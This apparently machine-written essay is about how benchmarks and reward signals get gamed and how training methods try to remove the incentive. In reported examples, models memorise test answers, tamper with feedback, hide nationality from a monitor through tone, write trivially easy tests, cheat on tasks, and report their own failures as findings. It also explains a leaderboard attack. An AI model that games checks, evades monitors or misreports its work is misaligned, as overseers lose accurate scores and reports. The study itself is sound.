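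They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But schools' averages on the state math test had a correlation of only 0.02 with their averages on the other math test. For individual students the correlation was 0.46, so the state test still gave some information about students, even though it was almost useless for telling which of these schools taught math well. Twenty schools from one part of Texas are too few to support a conclusion about the whole state, but the near-zero correlation is what one would expect if some schools coached much more than others.

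Another team at RAND, where Klein worked, had just praised Texas for its gains on the national test, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts. The two findings are compatible, because fourth-grade math scores on the national test did rise faster in Texas than in the rest of the country, but scores on the state test rose much more. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) point out in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* that such comparisons can depend on the choice of passing mark or score scale. Klein and colleagues didn't use passing marks but still had to choose a scale. That choice seems unlikely to explain gains two to three times as large on the state test.

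The national test worked as an audit because nobody gained by raising its scores. It also covered more material, since each student answered only some of the questions. But it gave no results for individual students or schools and didn't take place every year, so Texas couldn't have used it to decide who graduated.

### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

AI developers usually keep a test set separate from the training data. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, also hides the test's answers. Competitors upload their predictions, see a score on a public leaderboard, and try again. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and a competitor can combine what they learn from many scores.

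Suppose the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions come from coin flips, so there is nothing to learn. A competitor submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. Their scores average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The competitor then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, which turns a score of 49.6 percent into 50.4. The average score is now 50.4 percent.

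The competitor then answers each question by majority vote. On a typical question, about 504 sheets are right and 496 are wrong. Luck shifts that count by about 16 either way, so the majority is right only about 60 percent of the time. On new coin flips, the same method would score 50 percent.

| Random sheets submitted | Score of the best single sheet | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
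| 100 | 51.3% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 79% |

Picking the luckiest sheet gains very little, even out of 10,000. The damage comes from using earlier scores to build the next submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a slightly weaker version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. With 1,000 sheets, it would reach about 57 percent. They also show that rounding the scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, doesn't stop it. But Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, and it picks the winners using a separate set of answers that isn't used for the public scores.

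### Revealing less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by some margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the first random sheet would set the best score at about 50 percent. Only about one in 44 later sheets would score above 51 percent, and after that only one in 30,000 would score above 52. The competitor would be able to identify only one or two lucky sheets and would have almost nothing to combine.

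The Ladder guarantees that the leaderboard score stays close to the true accuracy of the competitor's best submission so far, however the competitor uses earlier scores. The guarantee is loose on a test of ordinary size. For 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 16 percentage points (with 95 percent confidence and the best choice of margin), which wouldn't rule out the coin-flip attack. But the limit grows slowly with more submissions, reaching only about 19 points at a million. Without the Ladder, a million random answer sheets could recover essentially every answer.

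In practice the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a test with 4,000 hidden answers, the error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition through the Ladder, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's.

The guarantee assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed to keep the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a competitor with 27 accounts would require 27 times as much.

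*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a more general method called Thresholdout. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

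Random answers score about 50 percent on both sets, so with a threshold of, say, three points, the coin-flip attacker would learn almost nothing about the hidden answers. Until the budget runs out, every reply will very likely be close to the model's true accuracy. The number of questions a developer can ask grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

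Hiding the standard and replacing it both guarantee that a score will carry over to new questions of the same kind. Neither would have helped in Texas, where scores carried over to each year's new questions but not to a different test of reading.

### Reuse did less harm than feared

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and for years it was the main test of whether a program could recognize objects. Researchers kept reusing the same test images and choosing designs that scored well on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues examined the effect of this reuse by collecting new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

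Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. A model that was one point ahead on the old images was typically more than one point ahead on the new ones. This is strong evidence that reuse wasn't the main cause of the drop, because reuse should have made the newest and highest-scoring models lose the most, and they lost the least. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that most of the drop came from a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched the new photographs to the old ones. After they corrected for it, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

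Kaggle provided a broader test, because each competition has a public ranking and a final one based on data that competitors never received scores for. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason. A researcher who uses the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder, even if the leaderboard shows every score. Kaggle competitors also had little reason to use the coin-flip attack, because its gains would have disappeared in the final ranking.

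### When the answers are on the web

The reassuring results come from a period when researchers could keep training and test data apart. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about a book, calls this split the "one simple trick" behind machine learning. Researchers can do whatever they like with the training set, then rank the models on the test set. But a language model's training data covers much of the public web, so it can easily include the test.

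One example is SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. The original fixes for these problems are public. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent, and OpenAI stopped reporting its own results. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The first was that many of the tests reject correct code. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The percentage covers only these hard problems, but it amounts to about 82 of the full 500. If those 82 were unsolvable from their descriptions, an ideal programmer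 would score about 84 percent.

The other was that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and check what they had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the problems. Given only a problem's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the problem and its fix.

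These two defects make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the test required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't say that they caused that rise, but near the top of the scale, remembering the answers may help more than programming better.

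OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leakage. Its problems are also public, so the advantage may not last.

### Private tries on a public leaderboard

A leaderboard can mislead even when there are no answers to leak. On Chatbot Arena, users vote on responses to their own questions, so the questions are always new. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the result they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

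If 27 versions are equally good and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is. New votes after the release would remove that advantage, but they would not remove an advantage gained by flattering voters. OpenAI's trial on new users similarly failed to catch GPT-4o's flattery. The Llama 4 version that first ranked near the top of the site was tuned for conversation and was not the version Meta released to the public.

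The private versions also work like extra accounts on a Kaggle leaderboard. If the site applied the Ladder to each version separately, one company could learn 27 times as much, so the site would have to treat all of a company's versions as one competitor.

### Two models with the same score

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index. But when people at Epoch graded the models by hand on tasks from their own work, Fable averaged 82 percent and Astra 65 percent. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

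*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that include designing graphics, planning research and analyzing data. A model's score is the share of items it satisfies on the checklist Epoch would use for a person. In an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that supplies a finished experiment and asks for the analysis would not catch this mistake.

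It would be a stretch to conclude that OpenAI trained its model to do well on benchmarks and Anthropic didn't. An index can hide differences in what models are good at. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the previous Astra scored slightly higher overall than the previous Fable, 166 to 164, but lower on software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch's work may suit Fable better. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organization, so another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite one.

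Hong and colleagues name training aimed at benchmarks as one reason why models are less useful than their scores suggest. Another is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade. Keeping the questions secret would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Secret tests or new ones?

A secret test makes it easy to compare models over time, because every model answers the same questions, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the problems. Benchmarks already often disclose too little about their methods. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight benchmarks Epoch reviewed, one passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge. A test is also hard to keep secret, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's online service sends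 the developer the questions.

New questions can't have leaked before they were written, but good ones are expensive. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems for SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 of the 500 problems it kept were still flawed. A smaller test is cheaper but gives noisier results. If a model answers 80 percent of 200 questions correctly, chance alone could easily shift its score by up to about 8 points from one year's test to the next.

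Changing the questions also makes it harder to measure progress. Texas handled this by including unscored trial questions in each test and using them to match difficulty from one test to the next. Epoch has a milder version of the problem. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers their average scores even if the models haven't changed, so anyone comparing results across rounds has to know which tasks each average includes.

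Neither hiding nor replacing the standard prevents indirect optimization, in which a developer never trains on a test but uses its scores to choose among models. Dwork and colleagues showed how to limit the part of this problem that comes from luck. The chance of being badly misled grows at most in proportion to the number of different sets of results the developer could have received.

On a hidden test of 10,000 questions, the chance that luck raises one model's score by three points or more is at most about one in 65 million. If the developer picks the best of 100 models once and learns only which one won, the chance is still at most about one in 650,000. After ten such rounds, there are 100¹⁰ possible sequences of replies, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, though the scores may still be accurate. If the test instead reports only "pass" or "fail" and shuts down after the second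 failure, there are only about 5,000 possible sequences for the first 99 replies. The chance that luck raises the hundredth model's score by three points or more is then below one in 10,000.

Developers can select for a test's biases even if they learn only whether each model passed. Suppose the graders prefer long answers. A developer who keeps the models that pass will tend to end up with wordier ones, without learning any of the hidden answers. New questions graded the same way would have the same effect.

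The best arrangement is probably the one that exposed the problem in Texas, which pairs a test that is easy to run for everyday use with a rare, more laborious audit that uses different questions and a different format. Epoch's hand grading could serve as that audit. It is slow, and its results are hard to compare between rounds, but those defects matter less in an occasional check than in a score that developers consult every day.

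An audit remains useful only while nobody optimizes for it. If Texas had started paying teachers for results on the national test, schools would have had a reason to coach for that test too. Likewise, monitoring a model's written reasoning loses value if training rewards the model for passing the monitor. Developers can't ignore a bad audit result, but each time they reject a model because of one, they optimize for the audit a little. They can limit this by looking for the cause of a failure instead of trying new versions until one passes, and by having a separate group run the audit and decide how much to reveal.

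## Can an AI be trained so that it gains nothing by influencing or exploiting its standard?

Secret tests and audits are meant to protect a standard from an AI that would score higher by getting around it. Researchers have also looked for ways to train an AI so that it gains nothing by getting around the standard. Some methods remove the reward for influencing the outcome or the judge, and in others the standard is no longer the thing to maximize.

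### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An AI that earns reward for accurate forecasts can earn more by making its forecasts come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a system called a counterfactual oracle to prevent this. It does nothing except answer questions, and it works like this:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle writes an answer.
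2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer.
3. Usually the answer isn't hidden. The oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote.
4. Occasionally the answer is hidden, and nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

The oracle's reward is zero whenever someone reads its answer, so it can't earn reward by influencing readers. It does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

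Suppose the device hides 1 percent of answers, and people ask how likely a bank run is. The chance is 10 percent if the oracle forecasts 10 percent or if nobody reads the forecast. But a published forecast of 95 percent would cause a panic and make the chance 95 percent. With squared error as the penalty, the expected penalties are:

| Forecast | Scored on every answer | Scored only on the hidden 1% |
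|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.0009 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.0081 |

Under ordinary scoring, a forecaster does better by starting the panic, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. Scoring only the hidden answers gives the alarming forecast nine times the penalty of the honest one.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. In a small simulation, Armstrong and O'Rourke had an oracle predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a prediction changed the profit. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 when the oracle published a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. This is not a defect when the prediction is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future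 risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them.

Other limits are more serious. With a 1 percent hiding rate, 1,000 questions produce only about ten training examples, and people never see those ten answers. They can't ask a second oracle those questions either, because the first might then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer. The automatic system also has to be able to score the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone will try the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

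### Could a better scoring rule do the same job?

A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score used in pretraining is one example. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work since has kept it.

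In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that can influence the outcome. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found cases in which only one honest forecast exists and a dishonest one scores higher. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

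This happens because the score is flat at its peak. With squared error, exaggerating by a small amount *d* adds only about *d*² to the penalty. But it also shifts the outcome, making it more predictable, and that benefit grows in proportion to *d*, so the benefit exceeds the added penalty when *d* is small enough. This is why the forecaster with the lowest error in the biased-coin example announced 75 percent when the true chance was 72.5 percent.

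Oesterheld and colleagues also proved limits on the dishonesty. Let *L* be the most that the true probability can move for each point of change in the forecast. For yes-or-no questions and squared error, their bound reduces to

gap between forecast and truth ≤ *L* × distance of the forecast from 50 percent

In the coin example, *L* is 0.1 and the forecast is 25 points from 50 percent, so the gap can be at most 2.5 points. The actual gap was exactly 2.5 points. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average error was about as large as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

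For yes-or-no questions, a different rule can make the gap as small as the designer likes, but only by penalizing errors at some probabilities far more than at others. If the penalty for a small error at probability *p* grows like *e*^(*Kp*), the gap is at most *L*/*K*. With *L* = 0.5, keeping the gap to one percentage point requires *K* = 50, and the penalty for a small error is then about 4,000 times as large at 67 percent as at 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

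*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model of yes-or-no forecasts that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues instead propose changing the training. If each update treats the latest outcomes as fixed, as ordinary retraining does, the forecaster can settle only on an honest forecast, but there may be several. In their example of a bank run, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each come true. Retraining ends at 10 percent if it starts below 60 and at 90 percent if it starts above, so the forecaster can cause a bank run without aiming to.

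### Leaving some effects out of the reward

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence the world because the actual state of the world doesn't affect its reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) predicted that the same idea would help with many other incentive problems. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applied it to AI systems that act. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs, if it is easy to manipulate for the worse and its proper state is hard to define. The AI earns reward for the effects of its actions, except for effects that pass through the delicate part. The designer calculates this reward as if the delicate part developed as it would under some default behavior.

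In one example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. A path-specific objective calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. A penalty for pushing would also work here, but nobody knows how to write the right penalty for changing someone's politics.

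A system can also influence people without being rewarded for it. In a simulated recommendation service, users became more interested in whatever they saw. A path-specific objective slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed users' tastes a little. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only where accidental influence is mild, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability and don't know how to prove. The designer also needs a model of how people would have developed otherwise, which experiments alone can't provide beyond a single step.

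### Rating an action the AI didn't take

An AI's actions can corrupt the feedback used to train it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing two actions independently at each step. The system carries out one action and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training adjusts only the rated one.

Suppose a supervisor rates an honest action 1 and a tampering action 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, the honest action gets 1 and the tampering action gets 10. In decoupled training, if the system carries out each action half the time, the honest action averages 1 + 5 = 6 and the tampering action averages 0 + 5 = 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so the honest action still scores higher.

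Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, and the agents could move the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
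| Feedback the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. The supervisor's rating already covers an action's long-term value, so the agent considers only that rating and gains nothing by creating chances to tamper later. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. However, the supervisor was unusually good because its ratings came from a network trained on the true reward.

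The mathematical guarantee holds only if tampering changes every rating by the same amount. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. An example would be a persuasive argument for trusting persuasive arguments.

### Rewarding one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a short-sighted method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its own reward, plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make this judgment without seeing the outcome.

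In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. By design, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as possible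 without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

A third experiment, in a simple grid world, shows how MONA can reduce performance. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could block a camera with a box and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned far ahead learned to do this, and fully short-sighted ones didn't. But when the researchers added noise to the approval signal, agents needed to look further ahead to solve the task at all. An overseer also can't approve a brilliant plan without seeing why it would work. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think the risks are too small to justify the lost performance.

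It matters that the overseer doesn't know the outcomes. When approval depended on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten application, the hidden signals came back. This is a drawback because people often discover that an AI has fooled them by seeing the outcome. For example, a user who learns that a flight was never booked will stop giving the chatbot good ratings. MONA omits that correction during training to remove the reward for multi-step schemes.

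### What an AI can exploit without influencing anyone

All of these methods work on influence, the third route to failure, and each leaves some way to raise the score:

| Method | What no longer pays | What can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Changing the outcome through readers | Exploiting errors in the automatic scoring |
| Path-specific objective | Changing the delicate part of the world | Exploiting errors in the rest of the reward |
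| Decoupled approval | Shifting all ratings at once | Actions the supervisor wrongly approves |
| MONA | Setting up rewards for later steps | Tricks that work in one step, such as flattery |

None of them would have helped with the tutoring metric, which the model couldn't influence. The coding model trained with MONA could still have written a program that contained only the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue, plausibly, that one-step tricks are usually easier to detect than long schemes, but people in Wen and colleagues' experiments missed many wrong answers that took only one step.

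### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Selection exploits cases that the designer of a standard never considered. An AI could avoid many of those cases if it took into account where its reward came from. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that an AI treat the reward it receives as a clue to the true one and avoid situations where its estimates of the true reward vary widely. It uses Bayes' rule:

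probability of a true reward, given the stated one ∝ probability that the designer would state this reward if that were the true one × prior probability of the true reward

The key assumption in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment.

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in a building without stairs and writes a reward that doesn't mention them. The robot then moves to a building where taking the stairs would save it 2 points. The reward would have worked equally well in training whether or not stairs were harmful, so the robot can't tell from the omission whether they are. If it estimates a 10 percent chance that taking them would do 100 points of damage, the expected value is 2 − 10 = −8, and the robot goes around.

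If the training building did have stairs, a designer whose robot kept falling down them would probably have changed the reward. Suppose the designer would keep the reward only 1 percent of the time if stairs damaged the robot, compared with 50 percent if they were harmless. An unchanged reward then lowers the chance of damage to about 0.2 percent, and taking the stairs is worth about 1.8.

The same reasoning applies to the tutoring metric. Its designers had never seen a model produce a fully repetitive plan, so the high score for repetition is weak evidence that they wanted repetition. There are also more general reasons not to take rewards literally. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people often reward things they only believe will help them reach their goals. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that inverse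 reward design reduced reward hacking in experiments.

Assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, extend this idea to everything a person does. The person and the AI both try to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the AI thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average. Asking first reduces the value by 1 but avoids the bad case, so it is worth 6 − 1 = 5 on average. Forging the person's "yes" gains nothing, because a forged answer gives the AI no information and the action is still worth −2. Uesato and colleagues note that this uncertainty gives an AI a reason to keep its sources of feedback reliable.

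All of this depends on the AI's uncertainty being roughly right, and Uesato and colleagues point out that it is hard to get accurate uncertainty from neural networks. If the robot had never considered that stairs might be dangerous, Bayes' rule wouldn't have made it careful. An AI with a wrong theory of how people express their wishes could also become confident about the wrong goal and stop asking. When the AI maximizes its estimate of what people want, that estimate becomes a new standard for search to exploit. Arbital's article on Goodhart's curse makes this objection to Bayesian corrections in general. The simple version of an assistance game also assumes that the person's goal is fixed, so it doesn't help with someone like Bob, whose preferences the AI can change.

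### Turner's argument against robust graders

The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects the search for a standard that can withstand optimization. The argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* runs roughly as follows:

1. For real-world tasks, nobody will find a grader that a very capable AI can't fool. There are too many possible plans, and Turner is 95 percent confident that some will get high grades for reasons unrelated to the goal.
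2. Such a grader is necessary only if the AI's aim is to get high grades. An AI that wants high estimates of how many diamonds it will make has a reason to fool the estimator. An AI that wants diamonds doesn't, because fooling the estimator makes no diamonds.
3. Training on a reward needn't make the reward the AI's aim. Each update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behavior. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue.
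4. Human values formed this way. The brain's reward system shaped people who care about friends or learning, and most of them don't aim to maximize the activity of that system.

Turner concludes that developers should try to give an AI the right values, and that neither the reward nor the values have to be perfect. Two students can do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning.

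One objection is that training still selects for whatever scores well, regardless of what the AI wants. When a rater approves a convincing wrong answer, the update strengthens whatever produced that answer. The tutoring model presumably had no desire for a high score, yet it produced the plans that scored too highly on the metric.

Turner's reply has two parts. The first is that a grader used for training has to be right only about what the AI does in training. The tutoring task allows 4²⁵ plans, or about a thousand trillion. To withstand unlimited search, a grader must not badly overrate any of them. A teacher supervising the training would have to judge only the plans the model produced, and could have marked down the first repetitive ones.

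Second, finding loopholes differs from wanting reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an AI a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Turner argues that models that write special cases to pass software tests are not doing this, and that the paper's original claim was not about such loopholes. Direct evidence is scarce because the same behavior can come from different motives. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, partly because language models learn about reward from text before they are trained with it.

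Turner is right that a reward doesn't automatically become an AI's goal, which makes the developer's task much easier than designing a grader for every imaginable plan. But the first part of the reply assumes that people can judge what does come up in training, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators often couldn't. Broken code that exploits a loophole is also still broken, even if the AI wasn't seeking reward. In METR's tests, o3 cheated even though it could tell, when asked, that users didn't want this, so training had evidently strengthened something other than a concern for users' wishes.

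The argument also doesn't cover every use of a grader. Turner limits the 2022 essay to a family of training methods called policy gradients, which includes the usual algorithms for RLHF. In best-of-*n* sampling, the grader picks the answer, so its errors affect the choice whatever the model values.

Turner expects that an AI that already has good values will protect them, much as a person might avoid situations that bring out their worst side. This works only if the good values form before the AI becomes skilled at fooling its raters, and developers have no reliable way to check whether that has happened.
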